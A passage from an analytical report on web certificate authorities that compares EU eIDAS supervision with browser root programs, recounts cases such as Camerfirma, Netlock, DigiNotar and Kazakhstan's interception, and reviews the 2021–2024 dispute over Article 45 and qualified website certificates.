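The eIDAS deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, but it covers only incidents that significantly affect the service or personal data. The provider has to tell the public only if the supervisor asks it to and the public interest calls for it. Supervisors send yearly reports to the Commission, which shares them with the European Parliament and the Council. States also publish summaries of significant incidents. Outside researchers cannot follow one provider's mistakes and promises over several years the way they did with Entrust.

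The difference in audit frequency is smaller in practice, because a QTSP that also wants browsers' trust needs yearly audits anyway. CSQA's 2021 audit of the Spanish provider Camerfirma, for example, covered exactly one year. But the two kinds of audit examine slightly different things. Mozilla's *CA/Camerfirma Issues* recounts how Camerfirma distinguished them when it changed schemes. In a WebTrust audit, the CA's management makes a statement about how it operated over a period, and the auditor examines that statement. In the ETSI approach used for eIDAS, the auditor certifies that the CA complies as of a particular date.

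The eIDAS system clearly provides stronger appeal rights and liability rules than browser root programs. A qualified provider that loses its status can challenge the supervisor in court, and people harmed by a provider have a realistic claim for damages. Browser makers can act sooner and on less evidence. The EU providers that browsers have stopped trusting since 2021 include Camerfirma and Netlock, whose cases show how much the two systems' decisions can differ.

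### Camerfirma

Camerfirma issued website certificates and also ran qualified services in Spain. Wilson (2020) opened a public review of the company's record on 3 December 2020, in *Summary of Camerfirma's Compliance Issues*, and invited the company to respond. Mozilla's list of problems had more than 20 entries.

Some of Camerfirma's failures were technical slips, but its explanations made them look worse. It missed the deadline for revoking certificates and, when pressed, said that it had relied on its auditors to notice such problems. It blamed its failure to disclose a subordinate CA on the absence of both the responsible employee and that person's backup, and it appointed a second backup. After Mozilla distrusted StartCom, Camerfirma let StartCom's chief executive check applicants on its behalf, and then misissued 162 certificates at StartCom's direction.

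Camerfirma also had problems under the European system. Its 2017–2018 audit recorded that it had misissued qualified certificates. When it moved from WebTrust to eIDAS audits in 2018, the new auditor found major faults and would not certify it until it had fixed them. To save money, Camerfirma had not run both audits in parallel, so no audit covered the 25 days from 14 April to 8 May. In 2020, browser rules required it to revoke three faulty subordinate CA certificates quickly. It replied that one supported smart cards in the health sector and that it needed its national supervisor's approval for the changes. A provider in both systems can face a browser deadline of a few days while it waits for a public authority's approval. The current regulation requires providers to give at least a month's notice of changes to a qualified service.

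By 28 January 2021, Chrome had decided to distrust Camerfirma (Böck, 2021, *Google Chrome distrusts Camerfirma*). Mozilla followed on 4 February, nine weeks after opening its review. Wilson (2021), in *Action on Camerfirma Root CAs*, cited slow incident reports, poorly controlled subordinate CAs and the gap in audits. Mozilla stopped trusting Camerfirma's 2008 roots for websites but continued to trust them for email. Camerfirma could apply again after an improvement plan and with a new key, but it said it was leaving the website certificate business.

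Two Camerfirma services for website certificates kept their "granted" status on Spain's trusted list until 16 November 2021, more than nine months after Mozilla's decision. One of them, approved in 2018, issued certificates under a 2016 root that Mozilla had refused to admit. The list does not include reasons for status changes, so the November withdrawal may have been a penalty or just a consequence of Camerfirma's exit from the business. Spain was able to act quickly, since it had withdrawn the other service's status in July 2017 and restored it less than four weeks later.

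Camerfirma remained a QTSP. Spain's September 2025 list still showed several of Camerfirma's certificate and timestamp services as granted, including some the supervisor approved after 2021.

### Netlock

Google decided to distrust Netlock, the Hungarian CA, after a similar build-up of small failures. In May 2024, Netlock created four intermediate CA certificates and did not disclose them in the browsers' shared database within the required seven days. In the public Mozilla Bugzilla thread *NETLOCK*, it missed its own deadline for a final report and left questions unanswered. Eventually one participant asked, "What needs to happen for this incident to be taken seriously?" A message about Chrome's policy included a warning of a "concerning pattern".

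*NETLOCK gyökértanúsítvány megbízhatóságának várható megszűnéséről a Google platformjain* (2025), from Hungary's national cyber institute (NBSZ-NKI), describes the likely reasons Google decided to stop trusting Netlock's root certificate. Netlock's staff had confused near-identical certificates when they registered the intermediate certificates. A test website that should always have had a valid certificate used an expired one for 23 days in April 2025. Netlock also missed weekly updates on open incidents because its internal approvals were slow. The institute thought none of these failures looked serious by itself. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), Google weighed them together, along with broken promises to improve, against the risk that any trusted certificate authority poses to the internet.

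Netlock (2025) accepted the decision, said it would work to regain Google's trust and arranged for partners to supply website certificates to its customers after July. It seems to have kept its qualified status, since it issued a new version of its practice statement for qualified certificates, NETLOCK's *Szolgáltatási Szabályzat Minősített Tanúsítványszolgáltatásokra* (2026), in May 2026, and a provider may offer a qualified service only while its state lists it. This evidence is weaker than the Spanish list is for Camerfirma because it comes from Netlock itself. It is less clear whether Netlock still issues QWACs. A NETLOCK draft from February 2026 still included them among its products, but a partner might issue them.

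### Why the verdicts differed

The supervisors and the browser makers judged Netlock by different criteria. Most of Netlock's known failures broke browser makers' rules on disclosure and progress reports, and the eIDAS regulation has no equivalent for most of those rules. A supervisor must also give a provider the chance to fix a fault, and a fixed fault is no longer a reason to withdraw the provider's status. Root programs treat a series of faults, each fixed late, as a reason for removal in itself.

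A CA's mistakes with website certificates also endanger every user of the browser, while mistakes with signature certificates mostly affect people who deal with the provider's customers. Withdrawing signature certificates could disrupt courts, hospitals and public offices. Mozilla made a similar distinction when it kept trusting Camerfirma for email. So a provider could deserve to lose browsers' trust but keep its qualified status for signatures. This does not explain why Camerfirma's website services stayed on the Spanish list for nine months. The supervisor may have had good reasons, but it did not have to publish them.

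Hungary's cyber institute described the system's strictness, under which a CA can lose its place over administrative errors, as a virtue, and did not defend Netlock against the American company. It counted 1,581 Hungarian certificates that would need replacing, 166 of them on government domains, and advised their owners to move to another internationally recognised CA at renewal.

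## How a trusted certificate authority can be used to intercept traffic

Browser makers removed Camerfirma and Netlock for careless administration, although nobody showed that users had been harmed. They take such carelessness seriously because anyone who gains control of a CA can read traffic that users believe is private. An intruder did this through a Dutch CA in 2011. Government CAs in France and India later issued unauthorized certificates for Google's domains, and Kazakhstan asked its population to install a root certificate made for interception.

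### What an interceptor needs

An interceptor needs a position on the network between the victim and the website, and a certificate for that website that the victim's browser accepts. Internet providers, mobile operators, employers and the owner of a café's wifi already have such a position. Others can get one by tampering with the domain name system (DNS), which translates a site's name into a network address, so that the victim's computer connects to their machine instead.

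The interceptor's machine answers in the website's place with a false certificate from a trusted authority. The certificate is the browser's only way to identify the website, and the false one passes all its checks, so the browser sets up an encrypted connection to the interceptor. The machine then opens a second encrypted connection to the real website and passes messages back and forth. Nobody else on the network can read either connection, but the interceptor can read and alter everything sent, including passwords.

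The victim sees the right address, the usual sign of a secure connection and, normally, the real contents of the mailbox or bank account.

Interceptors can get a false certificate from a certificate authority (CA) that browsers already trust. The CA may issue it by mistake, under pressure or after a break-in. Interceptors can also persuade victims to install a new trust anchor, then sign certificates for any site they like. *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020) notes that companies often install trust anchors on their own computers to scan traffic for malware. An intermediate CA certificate is especially useful to an interceptor because a device that holds one can produce a new certificate for each site a user opens.

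### DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It sold ordinary website certificates, qualified certificates for electronic signatures, and certificates for the Dutch government's own system, PKIoverheid. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues reconstructed the attack on DigiNotar for the Dutch interior ministry in *Black Tulip* (2012).

The intruder entered through DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder eventually controlled all eight CA servers. DigiNotar kept the CA servers' logs on the same machines, and the intruder had tampered with them, so a log with no sign of misuse was not proof that none had occurred. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more.

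DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July, when a routine test that had been broken started working again and detected certificates that were not in the company's records. It revoked the ones it found and hired a security firm, and by the end of the month it believed the incident was over. But it had missed a certificate that covered every Google site with a name ending in google.com.

Someone began using that certificate on a large scale on 4 August. The victims' browsers often checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. The server confirmed that it was, as it did for any serial number it did not recognise, which was standard practice at the time. Investigators could estimate the number of victims from the record of these checks, which came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of people, since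 several users can share an address and some old browsers never made the check.

Most of the other addresses the investigators sampled belonged to VPNs and similar relay services, which suggests that the attack also caught people in Iran who used these services to avoid local monitoring. The queries came in bursts that dropped off suddenly. Both patterns would make sense if the attacker fed forged answers to DNS servers. Such answers expire after a while, which would explain the drops, and they can mislead people who use a relay.

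On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from Chrome on a Google help forum. Chrome accepted only certain CAs for Google's own sites, a check known as pinning. Firefox and Internet Explorer had no such check and accepted the false certificate. Tori Egherman of Arseh Sevom, a human rights group, said that nobody would have known if the target had been Yahoo, according to Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011). The intruder also had a certificate for Yahoo's login page.

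Several traces led to internet addresses in Iran, and the Dutch government investigated whether the Iranian state was involved. *Black Tulip* does not name a culprit.

### What the Dutch government asked for

Browser makers acted within days of the forum post. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar entirely: it had known of false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own site; nobody knew how many there were; and attackers were using them. Comodo had also issued false certificates after a break-in earlier that year, but it reported them at once and was not removed.

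The Dutch government asked Mozilla to keep trusting DigiNotar's PKIoverheid certificates. Its computer emergency team believed that DigiNotar issued them separately and that the intruder had not reached them. Mozilla left them working in its first update. Within days, an audit led the government to withdraw that assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption. Investigators later found that the server behind those certificates held serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's records.

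Microsoft also made an allowance for the Netherlands, announcing that its update blocking all of DigiNotar's CAs would arrive there a week later than in other countries, at the Dutch government's "explicit request" (Forstrom, 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). The trade magazine CIO reported that the minister responsible, Piet Hein Donner, feared an abrupt withdrawal would stop government computers from exchanging data automatically. Dutch users could still install the update by hand.

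The government had good reasons for both requests, since tax and other public services relied on the certificates. But its first assessment was wrong, and if Mozilla had been required to follow it, Firefox users would have stayed exposed for longer.

OPTA, the Dutch telecoms regulator that supervised DigiNotar, moved more slowly than the browser makers. It ended DigiNotar's registration as a provider of qualified signatures on 14 September, about two weeks after Mozilla removed DigiNotar. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September. Its bankruptcy trustee objected to OPTA's decision on 26 September, and OPTA ruled on the objection the following February (*Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*, 2012).

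### Certificates for Google from France and India

In December 2013, Google found a false certificate for several of its domains that led back to ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. ANSSI ran a root certificate authority (CA) for official websites. A CA below it, at the French Treasury, had put an intermediate certificate into a commercial device that inspected encrypted traffic on an internal network. ANSSI told Google that the network's users knew about the inspection, but the device broke ANSSI's own rules. French officials blamed human error.

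Nobody has shown that the certificate reached the public internet, and Mozilla's *Revoking Trust in one ANSSI Certificate* (2013) states Mozilla's belief that it was used only on the internal network. But browsers everywhere accepted the certificates the device produced, so anyone who copied its key could have impersonated any website. Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson pointed out in a comment on the announcement that an organisation that wants to inspect its own traffic can create a private root and install it on its own computers. A stolen key would then put nobody else at risk.

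Google blocked the intermediate certificate at once. Nine days later, an update to Google's *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013) said that Chrome would accept certificates from ANSSI only under .fr and twelve domains for French overseas territories. The French government had also told Mozilla that it would need another 18 months to two years to meet browser rules. A request in Mozilla's bug tracker, *Distrust PM/SGDN's Root Certificate and Remove It*, asked Mozilla to remove the French root until then. Mozilla closed the request as fixed about three years later.

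In a less clear case from India, Google learned on 2 July 2014 of false certificates for its domains issued by the National Informatics Centre (NIC), a government body that ran several intermediate CAs. Those CAs were certified under the root of the Controller of Certifying Authorities (India CCA), the office that licenses CAs in India. Only Microsoft's root store included that root, so Firefox was safe. Chrome on Windows relied on Microsoft's store, so only Chrome's public-key pins protected Google's sites there.

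India CCA revoked NIC's intermediate certificates the next day. On 8 July it reported that NIC's issuing process had been compromised and that NIC had misissued four certificates, three for Google domains and one for Yahoo. But Google knew of others, and concluded in *Maintaining digital certificate security* (2014) that the scope of the breach was unknown. It saw no sign of widespread abuse. Google then restricted Chrome's trust in India CCA to seven domains and their subdomains, including gov.in and the sites of the central bank and a large software company.

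A supervisor had thus given an incomplete account of a breach under its own root, and an outsider with its own evidence had noticed. Wilson (2014), writing for an association of CAs, argued that browsers could still trust government CAs that followed the rules for commercial ones. That standard is sensible, but the French root had stayed in Mozilla's store for at least most of a year after its owner admitted that it did not meet the rules.

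### Kazakhstan asks its citizens to let it in

In November 2015, Kazakhstan amended its communications law to enable interception, requiring internet providers to apply a "national security certificate" to traffic with foreign countries. It also applied to have its root CA included in Mozilla's store. Mozilla refused because the audit reports were incomplete and it feared interception. The government dropped its plan after several organisations sued.

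On 17 July 2019, providers began telling customers to install a government root certificate on every phone, tablet and computer. One company warned customers by text message that without it they would have trouble reaching some websites. The official purpose was to protect people from fraud, hacking and illegal content.

Sundara Raman and colleagues studied the system without involving people in Kazakhstan, who might have faced legal trouble. A browser names the site it wants at the start of a connection, before encryption begins. The interception equipment reacted to certain names in connections entering the country as well as those leaving it. The researchers could therefore connect from North America to ordinary servers in Kazakhstan, ask for facebook.com, and see whether a certificate from the government's CA came back.

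The researchers tested connections to 6,736 servers. The equipment interfered with connections to 459 of them (7 per cent) from North America and to 1,598 (24 per cent) from a machine inside Kazakhstan. These figures are shares of the network routes tested, so they do not measure how many people the state spied on. All the affected routes passed through Kazakhtelecom, the state-owned provider.

The researchers then tested the 10,000 most popular domains and found that 37 triggered interception. Twenty belonged to Google, seven to Facebook and seven to the Russian company Mail.Ru. The rest included Twitter. The researchers concluded that the motive was probably surveillance, because a programme against fraud was unlikely to concentrate on social networks and email. The equipment ran on and off for 21 days, until 7 August, and the government said it would use the equipment again when there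 was a threat.

People who installed the certificate saw the normal padlock. Those who refused could not open most of the targeted sites, because the sites had told browsers never to let users click past a certificate warning. Until 19 July, the equipment used encryption keys so short that another government might have been able to break them.

On 21 August, Firefox and Chrome blocked the Kazakh root, even for people who had installed it themselves. Kazakhstan tried again with a new root in December 2020, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla blocked that one too. *Kazakhstan*, a later study by the internet-measurement project OONI and two partner organisations, covers further attacks of this type.

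### Russia's argument for its own trust anchor

Russia had a better justification for the state CA it set up in 2022, after many Russian sites lost their certificates because of sanctions. A government can reasonably object to a system in which foreign companies, following foreign law, can make its tax office's website unreachable in an ordinary browser. The Dutch government had a milder version of this problem in 2011.

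The Russian CA was meant to keep domestic sites working, whereas Kazakhstan's equipment targeted foreign sites that already had valid certificates. The technical power is the same. Someone who installs the Russian root to reach a bank also lets whoever controls that root sign a certificate for Gmail that the person's browser will accept. The root would serve its stated purpose with much less risk if browsers accepted it only for the sites that needed it and every certificate were publicly logged. Browser makers outside Russia can refuse the root, but they cannot protect someone who switches to a domestic browser that accepts it. A government with influence over both the CA and the browser faces no outside check on either.

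### How far the safeguards reach

Certificate Transparency (CT) has made the DigiNotar attack much harder to repeat. Chrome now requires receipts from public logs, so an intruder with a false certificate for google.com would have to publish it first or get help from log operators. Google would probably notice a published certificate within hours. CT would not have exposed Kazakhstan's interception, because browsers do not require receipts for certificates under a root that the user installed. This exception exists because companies run private CAs and have no reason to publish their certificates.

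Logs also help only when someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, Croatia's state financial agency, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission, according to Cloudflare (2025). Cloudflare, a US network company, uses that address for a public DNS service. An interceptor could have used the certificates to see which sites people looked up and to send those people to other sites. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone did. It learned of the certificates from outsiders about a year and a half after the first was issued, although it had good reason to watch the logs for its own best-known address.

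The certificates would not have worked in Chrome, Firefox or Safari, because none of them trusts Fina. Microsoft did trust it, which left Windows and Edge users exposed, as the blog Unmitigated Risk explains. Fina had only about 200 unexpired certificates.

Pinning exposed the DigiNotar certificate, but it protected only Google's sites and a few others whose pins Chrome carried. Browsers later let any site set its own pins, then dropped the feature. Sundara Raman and colleagues suggest that websites could help detect interception. Kazakhstan's equipment connected to real sites in a way that browsers almost never do, so a site could have recognised it and warned the user. The affected companies the researchers contacted were unable to share any data on this.

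Restricting a certificate authority to certain domains limits the damage it can do without breaking official sites. Chrome's restriction on ANSSI stopped it from vouching for google.com anywhere, including in France, but still let it vouch for a French newspaper or opposition party with a .fr address. Such a restriction therefore protects foreigners better than the state's own citizens, who are the more likely targets of domestic surveillance. Restricting India CCA to seven domains left much less room for abuse. Some software that copies Mozilla's root store cannot apply such restrictions.

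Completely distrusting a root certificate works best, but browser makers must be free to do it even against a government's wishes. It also protects only people who receive the update. In Kazakhstan, the state could easily issue a new root after each block.

### Certificate authorities under European supervision

DigiNotar, ANSSI and Fina were all in the EU, and two of the three were state bodies. The Dutch regulator had registered DigiNotar for qualified signatures, and Fina's CA is on the EU trusted list as an issuer of QWACs. Official status therefore does not keep out intruders or prevent misissuance. The rules have tightened since 2011, and a qualified provider that hid a break-in for six weeks would now violate a duty to report it within 24 hours. But DigiNotar had also passed the checks that browser makers required at the time, so its failure counts against both government supervision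 and the browser makers' checks.

None of these cases involved an EU government intercepting the public's traffic. The French Treasury came closest, but it was inspecting its own network. *Last Chance to fix eIDAS* (2023), which criticized the draft Article 45, argued that any member state could use a designated key to intercept traffic across the EU. This claim was about what states would be able to do, and past conduct in Europe gives it little direct support. The best evidence for it comes from Kazakhstan, which applied to join Mozilla's root store around the time it passed an interception law. Had Mozilla accepted, the government could have skipped the text messages, and many users would have noticed nothing.

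Governments can also pressure commercial CAs in their territory, many of which browsers already trust. State designation therefore has less effect on whether a government can obtain a false certificate than on what happens after someone finds one. Mozilla could end the Dutch exemption as soon as the facts changed, and Google could limit ANSSI and India CCA without asking the French or Indian governments. If the law had required all browsers to accept everything Fina's CA signed, the certificates for 1.1.1.1 would have put far more people at risk than just Microsoft's users, and only the Croatian supervisor could have withdrawn Fina's status.

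## The arguments over Article 45 from 2021 to 2024

Google and Mozilla could restrict or remove French, Indian and Dutch certificate authorities because no law stopped them. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a law that seemed to limit that freedom for every QWAC provider on an EU trusted list. The argument that followed lasted almost three years, much of it about what the proposal meant.

### From the proposal to the votes

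The Commission published its plan to revise the eIDAS regulation on 3 June 2021. Most of it concerned a digital identity wallet for Europeans. Article 45 would require browsers to recognise QWACs and show visitors, in a user-friendly way, who was behind a site. Mozilla had already objected to compulsory QWACs in October 2020, shortly after German industry called for European providers to be independent of browser makers.

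On 3 March 2022, cybersecurity experts warned in an open letter that the proposal would let certificates bypass the safeguards of the root programs, according to a chronology by Dikshit and colleagues. Mozilla began a public campaign that July. The Internet Society's *Civil Society Experts Voice Concern as New EU Digital Identity Regulation Finalized* (2023), a statement issued with three digital rights groups, describes an earlier "apparent compromise" under which QWACs would carry identity information and play no part in securing the connection. The groups complained that the later text no longer made this clear.

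The member states agreed their position unanimously on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament approved its own on 16 March 2023, according to the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2023). Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then met four times in private. Before the last meeting, a near-final text reached scientists and campaigners.

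They published a second open letter on 2 November 2023. It had about 335 signatures at first and more than 500 by the middle of the month. Google objected separately the next day, and Mozilla, Cloudflare, the Linux Foundation and others signed an industry letter. The negotiators reached agreement on 8 November without changing Article 45, but they added assurances for browser makers to Recital 32, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles of an EU law.

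The next day the Commission told journalists that the critics' fears rested on a "misunderstanding". Last Chance for eIDAS (2023), a Mozilla campaign site, complained on 15 November that the public still could not read the agreed text. The European Commission's *Minutes 53rd Meeting of the eIDAS Expert Group* (2024) record that the Parliament had published a provisional version on 8 November. If so, the campaigners had missed it for a week. The Council's own copy, dated 10 November, carried a marking that restricts distribution.

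The compromise went to the full Parliament on 21 February as the European Parliament's *Amendment 6* (2024), and members adopted it on 29 February. In a statement issued alongside the vote, the Commission assured browser makers that recognising QWACs would not restrict their security policies. The Council approved the compromise in March.

### What the 2023 draft required

Article 45 of the draft obliged browsers to recognise QWACs and display their identity data, with an exemption for small companies during their first five years of offering a browser. Article 45(2a) barred anyone from imposing mandatory requirements on QWACs beyond those in the regulation and the standards ETSI would write for it.

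Article 45a let a browser maker with "substantiated concerns" about a security breach take precautionary measures against "an identified certificate or set of certificates". The browser maker then had to notify the national supervisor, the Commission, the certificate's owner and the provider that issued it. The supervisor would investigate, and if it sided with the provider, the browser maker had to accept the certificates again.

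This procedure suited a case like DigiNotar's, where a browser maker could point to false certificates and block them the same day. It was poorly suited to Entrust, Camerfirma and Netlock, which browser makers removed for years of late reports and broken promises. It is hard to see how a poor record without a breach could have justified an emergency measure against an identified set of certificates.

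### Forced trust

The main complaint in the November letter was that each member state, and any third country the EU recognised, could designate cryptographic keys that browsers had to trust, and that browsers could withdraw that trust only with the government's permission. FIfF, a German association of computer scientists, reprinted the letter as *Open Letter regarding the eIDAS Regulation* (2023).

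The European Signature Dialog, which represents European trust service providers, answered the industry letter claim by claim. Its *ESD Experts Support Trilogue Compromise and Emphasize Necessity for Highest Security* (2023) pointed out that QWACs had existed since 2014 and that browsers had accepted them for eight years. It also denied that the draft forced any provider into a root store. According to the group, browsers only had to recognise a QWAC on the basis that its issuer was on the EU trusted list, and they could choose how to do so. But the group also summarised the law as not requiring inclusion "unless a QTSP is listed on the EU Trusted List", an exception that covers every QWAC issuer because only listed providers can issue QWACs.

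A briefing note for members of the European Parliament gave a different defence, that browsers would recognise QWACs only to display an identity. Parts of the note match the European Signature Dialog's statement word for word. In December 2023, several of the scientists behind the open letters replied to the note point by point. They explained that a TLS certificate both names the site and certifies the key that protects the connection. A browser that is not allowed to question a QWAC's contents must therefore accept its key as well. No standard then existed for separating the identity from the key.

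The scientists were right about the certificates in use at the time, though people in the industry had discussed a workaround since 2021. A site would use an ordinary certificate for the connection and present a QWAC beside it to state its identity. The draft's defenders were describing something like this arrangement, while its critics were describing TLS as it then worked. The draft's articles did not make clear to browser makers which of the two a supervisor would have in mind.

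Requiring browsers to recognise QWACs might have changed little at the time. A regulator told Dikshit and colleagues that every CA then issuing QWACs was also in the browsers' root stores, and that the real disagreement was over whose list counted. Mozilla and its allies warned that browsers might have to recognise CAs they had removed. The European Signature Dialog called this misleading, saying that providers join the EU trusted list only after rigorous checks and audits. But the lists had differed before, when Camerfirma's website services stayed on the Spanish list for nine months after Mozilla decided to distrust the company.

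### Blocked security upgrades

Google objected to the clause on extra requirements. In a short post, *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023), it warned that Article 45 could hold back web security "for decades". The scientists made the same point in more detail. They argued that the law set a maximum level of security instead of the usual minimum, and that browser makers could not exceed it without ETSI's permission. They were particularly worried about Certificate Transparency, because Chrome had imposed that rule without asking anyone's permission.

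The European Signature Dialog replied that QTSPs already followed the browsers' transparency rules and that browser makers could propose new ones to ETSI and other standards bodies. It added that under the new law browsers could "no longer arbitrarily change the rules that affect everyone". The group thus conceded the critics' main point, that browser makers would need other people's agreement, and defended it as an improvement.

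Much depends on how quickly a root program can change its rules. When Chrome decided to stop accepting P-256 CA keys, it gave the industry 102 days and held no ballot. On the critics' reading of the 2023 draft, Google would have had to seek a change in the European standards before applying such a rule to QWACs. That might have produced a better-explained decision, but it would probably have taken much longer than 102 days.

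The Commission read the draft differently. The negotiators had added a sentence to Recital 32 under which browser makers remained free to ensure web security "in the manner and with the technology they consider most appropriate". The scientists welcomed it but doubted its legal weight, because a recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot cancel it. They cited a recent judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to let a recital narrow a right under data protection law, though they acknowledged that the case was different. But under another sentence in Recital 32, precautionary measures were to be "without prejudice" to the duty to recognise QWACs on the national lists.

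Last Chance for eIDAS points out that the Commission and the European Signature Dialog, the providers' association, defended Article 45 with incompatible accounts of it. The Commission's experts saw no threat to the confidentiality of connections, while the association expected browser makers to lose their power to set rules alone. The critics' reading is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding, because the companies that stood to benefit from the law shared much of it.

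### Surveillance

According to the November letter, any member state acting alone could intercept the web traffic of any EU citizen. Mikuláš Peksa, a member of the European Parliament, compared mandatory QWACs to a law requiring citizens to give the government a house key (MLex, 2023).

Bitkom (2023), a German association of more than 2,200 digital companies, called such allegations wrong on legal and technical grounds. It stressed that a browser maker could suspend a suspicious certificate without waiting for an official's approval. It did not discuss what would happen if the supervisor then disagreed.

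The briefing note described the idea that EU states would spy by corrupting a provider as absurd. It argued that a state would have to do so without the auditor or the supervisor noticing, would run a high risk of discovery and legal action by the Commission, and had cheaper ways to spy. In response, the scientists cited Pegasus, the spyware that governments have bought to break into phones, as evidence that states will accept cost and legal risk. They pointed out that DigiNotar had also passed its audits. They also asked who could overrule a supervisor that ordered a browser maker to restore a certificate on national security grounds.

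The scientists overstated some of their evidence. They wrote that several governments, including one in the EU, had issued fraudulent certificates to intercept traffic, and that browser makers had responded by removing the roots. In the EU case, the French Treasury was inspecting its own network. Chrome restricted the French and Indian roots to certain domains and did not remove them at that point.

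The danger depended on combining the requirement that browsers accept QWACs for encryption with the ban on extra requirements. A state could hardly have kept a forged certificate secret unless that ban also stopped browsers from requiring public logging. The letter's claim that there would be "no effective recourse" was therefore fair on the harshest reading of the draft. On a milder reading, browsers would have had a good chance of catching the state, although a supervisor could still have delayed the consequences.

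### Sovereignty and the power of browser makers

Supporters also had a serious complaint about browser makers, which write the rules for certificate authorities. Google, one of those browser makers, also runs a certificate authority that competes with the others. Bitkom described browsers as gatekeepers that could refuse to accept European audit standards. The European Signature Dialog protested that browser makers "just do what they want" and that nobody could appeal. A supporter interviewed by Dikshit and colleagues traced the idea for Article 45 to 2011, when the Dutch government had to rely on Microsoft's goodwill to keep public services running after the DigiNotar break-in.

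The Internet Governance Project, a university research group that signed the open letter, defended the existing arrangement. It argued that a compromised root certificate immediately damages a browser maker's product, while officials are several steps removed from the consequences. It also argued that browser makers apply one set of rules worldwide, while a European mandate applies only in Europe. The difference in incentives is a good reason to expect browser makers to be strict, but not to expect Google to be fair to rival CAs.

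The scientists said their letter took no position on whether to regulate browsers. They argued only that legislators should not do so through a law on electronic identity or by forbidding strong security measures.

The supporters also gave a poor example of abuse when they accused browser makers of forcing the industry towards certificates that last 90 days. The scientists replied that about 60 per cent of certificates already lasted 90 days or less, and that shorter lifetimes leave fewer outdated keys in circulation.

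Critics also warned that an error by one member state would affect people in all the others. The European Signature Dialog replied that an error by one browser maker already has that effect. The comparison is fair for a CA, since removal from Chrome alone can end its business, but it is not quite right for users, who can install another browser if they dislike one browser's choices. The scientists pointed out that a mandate on every browser would take away that option.

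Both sides had money or influence at stake. The European Signature Dialog's members sell QWACs, and according to Last Chance for eIDAS the group met the Commission several times during the closed negotiations. The Internet Governance Project argued that QWACs need manual checks and would therefore create a high-profit market for European providers. It also predicted that free issuers such as Let's Encrypt would disappear from the EU unless they changed their methods, which went too far because websites would not have to buy a QWAC. The European Signature Dialog played down the industry letter because Mozilla, with 3 per cent of the market, was the only browser maker to sign it. Google, with a far larger share, had published its own objection three days earlier.

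### Knowing who is behind a site

As well as citing sovereignty, supporters of QWACs argued that people should be able to find out which company they are dealing with, that a supervised provider should be liable if it misidentifies that company, and that data protection law already expects organisations that collect personal data to identify themselves. One interviewee remarked that criminals' websites now have encryption too, so a secure connection does not show that the other party is honest.

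Critics pointed to Google's experiment with EV, in which hiding the company name had changed almost nothing. Paul van Brouwershaven, who has co-written articles in favour of QWACs, told MLex that people would read the information if every browser presented it the same way, which browsers had never done with EV. The regulator in the interviews said that Chrome had changed its indicators three or four times in two years, so users had no chance to learn them.

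This is a reasonable objection to the old evidence, but nobody has tested a uniform, compulsory display. Until someone does, the results for EV are the best guide, and they are discouraging. The Internet Society also worried that visitors would mistake a statement about ownership for one about security. In its view, browsers protect people best with secure defaults and warnings that appear only when something is wrong.

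A modern web page also loads material from dozens of servers, and it is unclear whether a QWAC for the main site should cover all of them. The regulator compared the site to a car manufacturer, which is responsible to the buyer for the tyres and the windscreen. Another supporter doubted the comparison, because an attacker can insert material into a web page without the site's operator knowing.

Several experts whom Dikshit and colleagues interviewed no longer saw ordinary visitors as the main audience for QWACs. They expected the certificates to be most useful to trained staff and to software that checks a company's identity automatically, as banks already do with payment firms. One suggested using them to check the links in QR codes, because people cannot see in advance where those links lead. These uses are more plausible than a badge in the browser, but they have little to do with the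 reason given in Recital 32, that users would have confidence in a site that had been authenticated.

### Other governments

The Internet Society and its partners warned that a mechanism built into browsers for the EU would be available to governments with lower standards, and noted that at least two countries had already tried to insert their own roots. The Internet Governance Project drew a parallel with privacy law, where China modelled its data protection act on the EU's and added government security reviews for data leaving the country.

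Supporters said less about the objection that other governments would follow the EU's example than about any other. The European Signature Dialog addressed only the related fear that the web would fragment, with some sites triggering warnings outside Europe. It thought this extremely unlikely and "not a serious issue worth discussing". Kazakhstan and Russia had the idea of a state root without an EU law, but they lacked a respectable precedent to cite when Mozilla or Google refused them, and the 2023 draft might have supplied one.

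### A study of the whole dispute

Dikshit and colleagues tried to map the arguments without taking sides. They found only four academic studies that dealt with QWACs in any depth, so they added 132 laws, standards, position papers, news reports and opinion pieces. They broke down all 136 documents using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, which separates a claim from the evidence for it, the reasoning that connects the two, the authority behind that reasoning, any qualifications, and possible rebuttals. This produced 1,237 coded pieces, which they merged into 20 arguments, 9 for QWACs and 11 against.

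They then interviewed 15 experts for about an hour each to test and correct the map. Six were supporters, five were critics and four were neutral.

| Theme | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Security and trust | Stronger proof of identity; a visible sign of trust; protection from fraudulent sites | Users no more alert to risk; ineffective trust signals; weaker privacy; new ways to attack |
| Governance and authority | Fair competition; digital sovereignty; the EU single market | Government surveillance; damage to neutral global trust; conflict with root store rules |
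| Compliance and interoperability | Fit with EU trust services; fit with EU cybersecurity law; accountability | Fragmentation; loss of technological neutrality; cost and complexity; existing measures work better |

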